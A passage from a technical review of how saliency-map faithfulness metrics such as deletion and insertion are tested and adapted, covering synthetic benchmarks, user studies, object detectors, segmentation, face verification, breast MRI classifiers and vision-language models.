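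The infidelity score probably reflects a mismatch of units. The tree's output always lies between −0.92 and 0.92, so its squared change is at most about 3.4. An average error of 86 million must therefore come almost entirely from the size of the changes the map predicts, and is not evidence that the map marks the wrong pixels.

The map's values may also be wrong even though its list of pixels is right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by impurity, a measure of how well a test sorts the training images. That weight can differ from how much the pixel affects the prediction for a particular image, so a correlation below 1 could be correct.

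The study would be more informative if it had also scored wrong maps. If the correct map scored 0.22 on Region Perturbation and every wrong map scored 0.05, the metric would be distinguishing the correct map from the wrong ones.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made a dataset in which they can remove evidence without leaving a hole. It contains computer-generated birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, they render the same scene again without it. They randomly removed parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution.

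They removed each part in turn and treated the drop in the target logit as the part's true importance. To compare a saliency map with these drops, they added up its values inside each part. They also checked whether the prediction changed when they removed all the parts that the map marked as important, and whether it stayed the same when only those parts remained. The results for three familiar methods were:

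| Model | Method | Prediction changes without the marked parts | Prediction stays with only the marked parts | Rank correlation with true importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | RISE | 70% | 73% | 0.46 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 93% | 97% | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 92% | 92% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 74% | 75% | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 69% | 74% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 88% | 94% | 0.18 |
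| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 70% | 71% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 68% | 67% | 0.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 85% | 86% | 0.30 |

(Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlations to run from 0 to 1. The table converts them back.)

On the vision transformer, Integrated Gradients was best at picking out a set of parts that decides the prediction, while RISE was best at ordering the parts by importance. The images had no holes in them, so holes cannot explain this disagreement. The disagreement supports the view of Shanklin and colleagues that metrics can disagree because they test different things. Small gaps in the table mean little, though, because some percentages moved by 10 to 13 points when Hesse and colleagues trained the vision transformer a second time.

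The correlations are low, especially on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the maps find the important areas but don't show their relative importance, or that one number per part is too simple a description of the network. Redundancy among the parts may also lower the correlations. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 possible combinations, about four in five should be identifiable from the tail, wings and beak alone. Removing one part may then have little effect, making the true order of the parts hard to recover.

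The "true" importances also depend on the choice of test, since they are the values you would get by occluding one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats the parts as if the model processed each one separately.

The dataset's overall score, an average over several tests, also needs careful interpretation. LIME's maps here only mark pixels as important or not, so two of the tests do not apply and count as 0, which lowers its overall score to about 0.30. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, taking absolute values lowered the overall score from 0.81 to 0.75. Hesse and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings from pixel-level metrics.

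The experiments rank explanation methods but do not evaluate the deletion and insertion scores. The dataset could also be used for that, by computing both scores for the same maps and checking whether they rank the methods in the same order as the part-based tests.

### Would a network trained on photographs behave the same way?

A metric that works on cartoon birds or decision trees may fail on a classifier of photographs, which contain many more overlapping cues. Decision trees are especially different from the usual classifiers because, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge, they test single pixels scattered over the image, while a convolutional network responds to local patterns. A tree has no filters that could react to the edges of a black square, so it cannot reproduce missingness bias.

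Hesse and colleagues accept that their bird images do not fully represent natural images, and compare the dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment. They argue that it remains valuable as long as explanation methods struggle even on these images. This is a good argument when a method fails, because nobody should assume that a method that marks the wrong parts of a simple bird will mark the right parts of a photograph. But success on the birds is much weaker evidence that a method works on photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

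Using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the parts hardly changed the results, which suggests that the cartoon style matters little. The task was still unusually clear-cut, because only the five separate parts identified the species.

Lin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by planting a known cause, adversarial patches, in real photographs. This allowed them to use an ordinary classifier, but they knew only about the cause they had planted.

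### Using theory in place of a known answer

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, used ordinary networks and relied on theory to rank the methods. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it compares the image with an explicit baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it averages out noise. ROAR did not produce this order. It rated all three worse than random, and Integrated Gradients ranked first among them on one dataset and last on another.

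They trace the problem partly to negative values. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels with negative values stay in the image, where they can reveal the class. Suppose a husky's fur adds 1 to the logit for "husky" and 3 to the logit for "malamute", the only other class. If the "husky" logit is 3 higher than the "malamute" logit without the fur, it is only 1 higher with the fur, and the probability of "husky" falls from 0.95 to 0.73. The fur therefore gets a negative value, although it is evidence of a husky. A retrained network can learn to use the fur, so accuracy stays high.

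Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. To save time, they fine-tune only the network's final layer, on 10% of the training images, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute values. The figures below are the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better:

| Dataset and model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
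|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

The expected order appears in every row except the last. Cai and colleagues blame that exception on Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path from the baseline to the image and can miss effects that cancel out along the way. For example, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs of the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ a value of 0, although resetting either one alone to 0 would change the output.

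This explanation may be right, but theory is not an independent check if agreement with it counts in favour of the metric while disagreement counts against the explanation method. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage in these tests because they fill removed pixels with the same baseline it uses.

### Are better-scoring maps more useful to people?

A map is useful if it helps someone with a task, such as noticing a classifier's mistakes. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but too complex for anyone to understand. A map can also be useful without being faithful, but *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may trust a map merely because it highlights what they consider important.

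User studies can show whether a metric's scores predict how much a map will help people with a particular task, but not whether the metric measures faithfulness.

### Recognising an emotion from the marked pixels

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 people partly hidden photographs of angry and happy faces. They ranked the pixels with plain gradients, LRP or guided backpropagation, and revealed the top 5% first, then more in steps up to 60%. At each step, participants chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

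Participants were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients. When between 6% and 15% of the pixels were visible, almost twice as many people gave an answer with guided backpropagation as with gradients.

Biessmann and Refiano also measured the classifier's performance on the masked photographs. This resembles insertion, but they did not compute the insertion or deletion score. The classifier's performance gave no clear ranking of the three methods and did not match the participants' ranking.

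The classifier seriously weakens this comparison because it is too inaccurate to show much about which pixels matter. It was right on about 59% of the faces, while always answering "happiness" would have been right on 61% (69 of 114).

The participants' task was also to recognise the emotion, not to understand the classifier. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but the outlines it marks, of eyes and a mouth for example, are probably just what people need to recognise an expression. A map can therefore help with this task without being faithful to the classifier. It may also mislead people, because when the classifier was wrong and few pixels were visible, participants tended to give the same wrong answer as the classifier more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods.

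### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants an image with the classifier's predicted label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. These are the average accuracies, including images that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier:

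| Additional information | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a region of a given size that keeps the target score as high as possible. The salient-object map comes from a separate network that marks the most prominent object, so it does not depend on the classifier. On ImageNet, it did about as well as the other heatmaps, with no statistically significant differences between them. On dog breeds, participants shown Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those given no explanation.

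Heatmaps looked more helpful on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the images by how often each kind occurs in practice, and report an accuracy of 84.79% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.77% with heatmaps.

They compared participants' performance with three automatic scores that measure overlap with boxes people drew: the pointing game, IoU, and the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. All three correlated poorly with performance. The comparison did not include deletion or insertion, so the result is not evidence against removal metrics.

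### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin and colleagues did include the deletion metric. Their participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images without a map. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from the 723 who passed their checks.

In one of the three tasks, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves by details that most people would not know to look for. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

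Usefulness after *K* examples is the ratio

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of participants who studied with maps}}{\text{accuracy of participants who studied without maps}}$$

so a value above 1 means that the maps helped. Participants studied five examples before each of three tests, and these are the overall results:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
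| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with deletion scores for the six methods. The relation was weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful for the huskies and leaves. In an appendix, they extend the comparison to insertion and μFidelity, a correlation metric. They conclude that none of the faithfulness metrics seemed to predict usefulness.

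This study provides the most direct evidence of the three, but it has few data points. With only six methods per task, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Usefulness also varied little on the leaves, and no method helped significantly on the foxes, so a moderate relation between deletion scores and usefulness could easily have gone unnoticed.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. A map may correctly mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour decided the prediction. In support, they report that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so similarity may not be the whole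 reason.

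## How are the metrics adapted to detectors, medical images and vision-language models?

The main change is to the target score. An object detector outputs boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel and a vision-language model generates text, so none of them gives a single class probability to record as parts of the image disappear. Researchers have to choose another score, and can then compute deletion and insertion as before. However, the new score may also depend on factors unrelated to the saliency map, such as the detector's initial confidence or how much of the answer the vision-language model could guess from the question.

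### Object detectors

A detector proposes many boxes for one image. Each proposal has a position, a probability for each class and, in some detectors, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. Hiding part of the image can move a box, change its class or make it disappear, and the new output doesn't show which proposal corresponds to the original detection.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, deal with this by comparing the original detection with every proposal on the altered image. Write *L* for a box, *P* for its class probabilities and *O* for its objectness. The similarity between the original detection $d_t$ and a proposal $d_j$ is

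$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. The target score is the highest similarity of any proposal. For example, if one proposal has an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, its similarity is 0.50. If the only other proposal has values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9, its similarity is 0.45, so the target score is 0.50. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a proposal needs high values for all of them to score well.

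D-RISE replaces the class probability in RISE with this score. It usually uses 5,000 masks, which takes about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3. It can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, because the target can be any box and class. In one photograph, the map for an undetected backpack highlighted its straps.

Deletion and insertion record the same similarity score. These are the results for YOLOv3 on COCO:

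| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
| D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |

D-RISE is clearly ahead on insertion but barely ahead of plain gradients on deletion. The comparison also favors D-RISE because it builds its maps from the same score that the test records, while the other two methods explained only a class probability.

A single score doesn't show what went wrong with the detection. The score halves whether the objectness halves or the box drifts until its overlap halves, so recording the three factors separately would help. The score can also be misleading in crowds, because if hiding pixels makes one person's box disappear, a neighbour's box that overlaps it with an IoU of 0.4 can keep the score near 0.4.

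Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a case where the correct explanation was known. They trained a detector on images with a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot into the background, the detector could produce a false hydrant detection, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This is encouraging, but they give only examples and do not score the maps.

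### Confident detections seem to get worse explanations

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested whether D-RISE maps for an off-the-shelf YOLOv8s detector are equally faithful on PIE and JAAD, two sets of street scenes filmed from moving vehicles. From each dataset, he took 300 correctly detected pedestrians, 100 each from the low, middle and high thirds of the detector's confidence. He cropped each image to about three times the height and width of the pedestrian's box to avoid wasting removals on distant background, and set removed pixels to zero.

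The target score is the IoU with the original box multiplied by the detector's confidence. Write $f_0$ for its value on the crop before any pixels are removed. Lower deletion scores are better:

| Dataset | Confidence | Mean $f_0$ | Deletion | Deletion ÷ $f_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
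| JAAD | low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

(The last column simply divides the two averages and is not in the paper.)

Taken literally, the deletion scores mean that the detector's most confident detections get the least faithful maps. But a raw area also grows with the score at which the curve starts. Across all 600 pedestrians, the rank correlation between $f_0$ and the deletion score was 0.76. Dividing by $f_0$ removes most of the trend, as the last column shows, but Florez-Zela found this unstable for individual pedestrians whom the detector barely recognised in the crop. He therefore compared the datasets within bins of similar $f_0$:

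| $f_0$ | Pedestrians (PIE, JAAD) | PIE deletion minus JAAD deletion | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 30, 76 | 0.005 | 0.382 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 47, 40 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 69, 61 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 122, 81 | 0.048 | < 0.001 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 32, 42 | 0.011 | 0.382 |

In the three middle bins, the maps for PIE scored significantly worse than those for JAAD. The differences were not significant in the outer bins, where two of the four groups have only about 30 pedestrians. Florez-Zela concludes that developers should check explanations separately for each driving environment before relying on them.

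That is sensible advice, although the gap may not come from the maps. If PIE's pedestrians are easier to recognise from a few remaining pixels, then any ranking would get a higher deletion score there. A random ranking in each bin would test this, but the study compares D-RISE only with EigenCAM, which marks the dominant pattern in a layer's activations whatever the detection. EigenCAM scored much worse (0.350 against 0.112 on average), and its gaps between the datasets were not significant in any bin. Florez-Zela also mentions pedestrian size, occlusion and lighting as possible confounders. (The paper gives the largest share of pixels removed as 50% in the text but 30% in a table.)

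### Segmentation

A segmentation model gives every pixel its own class probabilities. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, reduce them to one number by averaging the probability of class *c* over a target region *M*:

$$\text{target score} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} p_i$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the region and $p_i$ is the probability of class *c* at pixel *i*.

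They then replace the map's top-ranked 20% of pixels inside the region with a mean value and record the relative drop in average probability, called the target deletion drop. They repeat this with the top 20% of pixels outside the region to get the off-target drop. If the average probability is 0.80 and falls to 0.50 in the first test and 0.72 in the second, the drops are 37.5% and 10%. A large target drop is good, and they treat a large off-target drop as bad because it suggests that some of the map's evidence lies outside the object.

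The off-target drop assumes, like the pointing game, that the model should rely on the object itself. If a model uses the road to segment a car, a faithful map ranks the road first among the outside pixels and therefore scores worse than a map that ranks them at random. This benchmark also takes the region *M* from human annotation, though the model's own predicted region would work just as well for the target drop.

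The benchmark covers three networks and two datasets of everyday photographs. A method that hides the cells of a 14 × 14 grid one at a time had the largest target drops, partly because it ranks cells by the drop in the same average that the test measures. The paper's own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution, combines this grid map with a gradient map and beat the gradient map alone in all 17 runs. A different method, which produces broad maps, came first on insertion, so Sakib and colleagues advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

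Relative drops can also be badly distorted. For one gradient method on one network, the average size of the off-target drop was about 2.57, although a probability cannot have a relative drop greater than 1. Some scores must therefore have risen steeply when outside pixels were hidden. This probably happened on images where the network had barely recognised the annotated object, since dividing by a tiny starting probability turns even a small rise into a large relative one.

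### Face recognition

A face verification system has no class to explain, because it takes two photographs and declares a match if the similarity of their features exceeds a threshold. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, use the system's accuracy over a whole test set instead. For deletion, they remove a percentage of the most salient pixels from every photograph, such as the top 10%, measure accuracy, and repeat with larger percentages. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage removed. For systems that look up a face in a database, they replace accuracy with the share of searches in which the right person is among the *N* closest matches.

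A face pair needs two kinds of map. One marks the regions that make two faces look similar to the system, and the other marks those that make them look different. Lu and colleagues test the first kind on pairs that show the same person and the second kind on pairs that show different people. Their own method, CorrRISE, hides random patches of one photograph and correlates the visibility of each pixel with the similarity score. Positive correlations go into the similarity map and negative ones into the dissimilarity map. These are results in percent on LFW, a standard set of face photographs:

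| Method | Same person: deletion | Same person: insertion | Different people: deletion | Different people: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| xSSAB | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| CorrRISE, modified | 23.46 | 87.17 | 63.65 | 93.60 |

CorrRISE has the best deletion score for similarity maps and the worst for dissimilarity maps. Lu and colleagues explain that two strangers already have a low similarity score, so hiding a patch barely changes it. In the modified version, they also paste patches of one face onto the other. The similarity then starts high, and a patch that differs lowers it noticeably. This helped a lot, but the gradient-based methods xSSAB and FGGB still have much better deletion scores.

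Damaging the images also affects accuracy differently for matching and non-matching pairs. Damaging a photograph tends to lower its similarity to another photograph of the same person, which breaks the match and improves the deletion score. Photographs of two strangers usually remain a non-match however badly they are damaged, unless similar holes in both make them look alike. Lu and colleagues avoid this last problem when making their maps by masking one photograph at a time, but the test masks every photograph in the dataset.

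### A breast MRI case study

Medical classifiers usually output class probabilities, so the remaining choices are what to replace the removed tissue with, how large a piece to remove and which class to explain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* studied these choices on 1,022 single-breast MRI scans from the ODELIA challenge, labelled as no lesion, benign lesion or malignant lesion. The researchers trained a classifier on 792 scans, validated it on 114 and tested the explanations on the other 116. The classifier passes each slice through a vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was best at recognising malignant lesions.

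The study compares four ways to remove a patch. Black and white use intensities far outside the range of any test scan, and the third option uses the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so nothing has to replace it. Lower deletion scores are better:

| Method | Black | White | Scan minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
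| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM weight the transformer's attention by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

With black patches, every method scores almost the same as a random ranking. All the scores are close to 1/3, the average over the three classes for a classifier that gives the same answer to every altered scan. Patches filled with the scan's lowest intensity are also dark, but the classifier has seen that value before, and the best method beats a random ranking by 0.153. With attention masking, the lead is 0.176.

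The results in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places in every column, and HiResCAM is always last. Where neighbouring methods swap places, the differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. The replacement does, however, greatly change how well the test separates good maps from random ones.

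The study also looked at whether a map explains one class or the prediction in general. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage against maps made for the class under test. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. These are the results with attention masking:

| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
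|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 | | 0.562 |
| Attention Rollout | | 0.413 | | 0.565 |

With averaging, Grad-CAM lost its entire lead over the attention maps and came close to the random baseline, which scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. Gradient Attention Rollout lost most of its lead. According to the study, part of the advantage of class-specific methods therefore comes from knowing the class. This is plausible for these two methods, but Grad-SAM and HiResCAM hardly changed. The averaged maps also use absolute gradients, which could have worsened Grad-CAM's scores in other ways.

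The researchers name two more choices that could matter but test neither. One is whether to track the predicted class or the correct one, which differ for 43% of the scans with this classifier. The other is the size of the piece removed. For a scan made of slices, an evaluator could remove patches, whole slices or both. *READ* (2026) similarly ranks whole video frames, patches within each frame, or all patches in all frames together.

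*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends attention masking for transformers, separate comparisons for class-specific and general maps, and a quantitative test before any clinician interprets a map. It warns against judging a map by whether it highlights the lesion, because most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant example but received very different scores. The evidence comes from one task and one moderately accurate classifier.

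### Scoring the likelihood of an answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Asking it again after each removal could produce a differently worded answer every time, which would be hard to compare. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and measure how likely the model finds it as the image changes. For an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, a question *q* and an altered image *x′*, the average log-likelihood is

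$$\ell(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x', q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, rescale it so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image *x* scores 100:

$$\text{score}(x') = 100 \times \frac{\ell(x') - \ell(x_\emptyset)}{\ell(x) - \ell(x_\emptyset)}$$

If the log-likelihood is −0.2 with the intact image, −1.2 with a blank one and −0.6 after removing some pixels, the score is 60.

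One saliency method for vision-language models adds up how much each part of the image contributes directly to the model's output through its attention layers, and needs no extra runs of the model. Its evaluation on Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 1,000 images from each dataset and reported the score after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, instead of the area under the curve. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers, and TAM is another method designed for vision-language models.

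| Dataset and method | Deletion 5% | 15% | 30% | Insertion 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, Saliency-R1 | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 45.22 |
| COCO captions, AttnLRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | 45.67 |
| COCO captions, TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | 23.54 | 45.24 |
| COCO captions, Grad-CAM | 86.19 | 82.44 | 78.34 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 28.02 |
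| OpenPSG, Saliency-R1 | 71.52 | 59.31 | 49.14 | −2.71 | 9.18 | 35.87 |
| OpenPSG, AttnLRP | 84.55 | 71.45 | 58.50 | −11.77 | 3.93 | 39.66 |
| OpenPSG, TAM | 82.90 | 77.03 | 69.82 | −3.69 | 8.40 | 30.92 |
| OpenPSG, Grad-CAM | 87.29 | 82.50 | 76.56 | −7.12 | −2.33 | 16.10 |

Saliency-R1 has the best deletion scores throughout. On insertion, TAM is well ahead at 15% of the pixels on COCO, and AttnLRP is ahead at 30% on both datasets. The negative scores mean that a few patches on a blank canvas made the answer less likely than no image did, perhaps because they suggested a different scene. Removing the top 5% of pixels causes a 29-point drop on COCO, but restoring them recovers almost nothing. The table has no random ranking, so we can't tell how much of that drop removing a random 5% would have caused.

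*Saliency-R1* also trains models to keep their saliency inside boxes that people drew, and describes this as making the reasoning more faithful. The training raised the 7B model's pointing accuracy from 24.49% to 38.63% and improved answers on several benchmarks. But overlap with human boxes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The removal test in the table used a model without this training, so it supports the saliency method but doesn't show that the training made the reasoning more faithful.

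### When the model can answer without the image

A vision-language model asked for the colour of a banana in a photograph can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. Removing pixels then barely changes the likelihood of the answer, however good the saliency map is. Rescaling the likelihood also becomes unstable, because the blank and intact images give nearly the same value.

Vision-language models often answer visual questions correctly without seeing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 visual questions to five models without the images, and at least one model answered correctly on 2,190 of them (46%). Lucky guesses on yes/no and multiple-choice questions inflate this figure. Seeing the image improved accuracy by anywhere from 1 percentage point on a set of medical exam questions to 77 points on questions about scanned documents. In *Watch Before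 You Answer* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 33.4% of image questions right at least once in ten attempts without the image, but only 1.0% right every time.

When a model answers correctly without the image, the wording of the question is often the reason. *SurgCheck* (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions about surgical images. Without the images, its accuracy at naming the surgical action fell only from 79.4% to 72.6%. Rewording the questions, for instance by replacing the name of an instrument with "tool", lowered it to 29.7% even with the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) offers questions that are better suited to a removal test, because open models almost never answer them correctly without the image.

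An evaluator can also restrict the score to the words that depend on the image. Much of any sentence is predictable from grammar, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the effect of the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) selects the visually relevant tokens with a log-likelihood ratio, which gave the best deletion and insertion scores overall. In the same paper's comparison of replacement values, a blurred image worked better than zeros or noise.

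Long answers add another problem, because each token's likelihood depends on the tokens before it. If the model's reasoning begins "the bus is red" and its final answer is "red", the final answer stays likely on a blank image, since the model can copy it from its own text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores complete responses, including the reasoning, and reports two versions of each metric. One removes parts of the image only, while the other ranks image and text tokens together. The joint version can show that the text mattered more than the image, which an image-only test would miss.

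A simpler check is to give the model the image alone, then the text alone, and see which reproduces its original answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses this check to sort answers by whether they need the image, the text, either one or both. When either one is enough, the model can still answer from the text after parts of the image are deleted, so a poor deletion score is weak evidence against the map.
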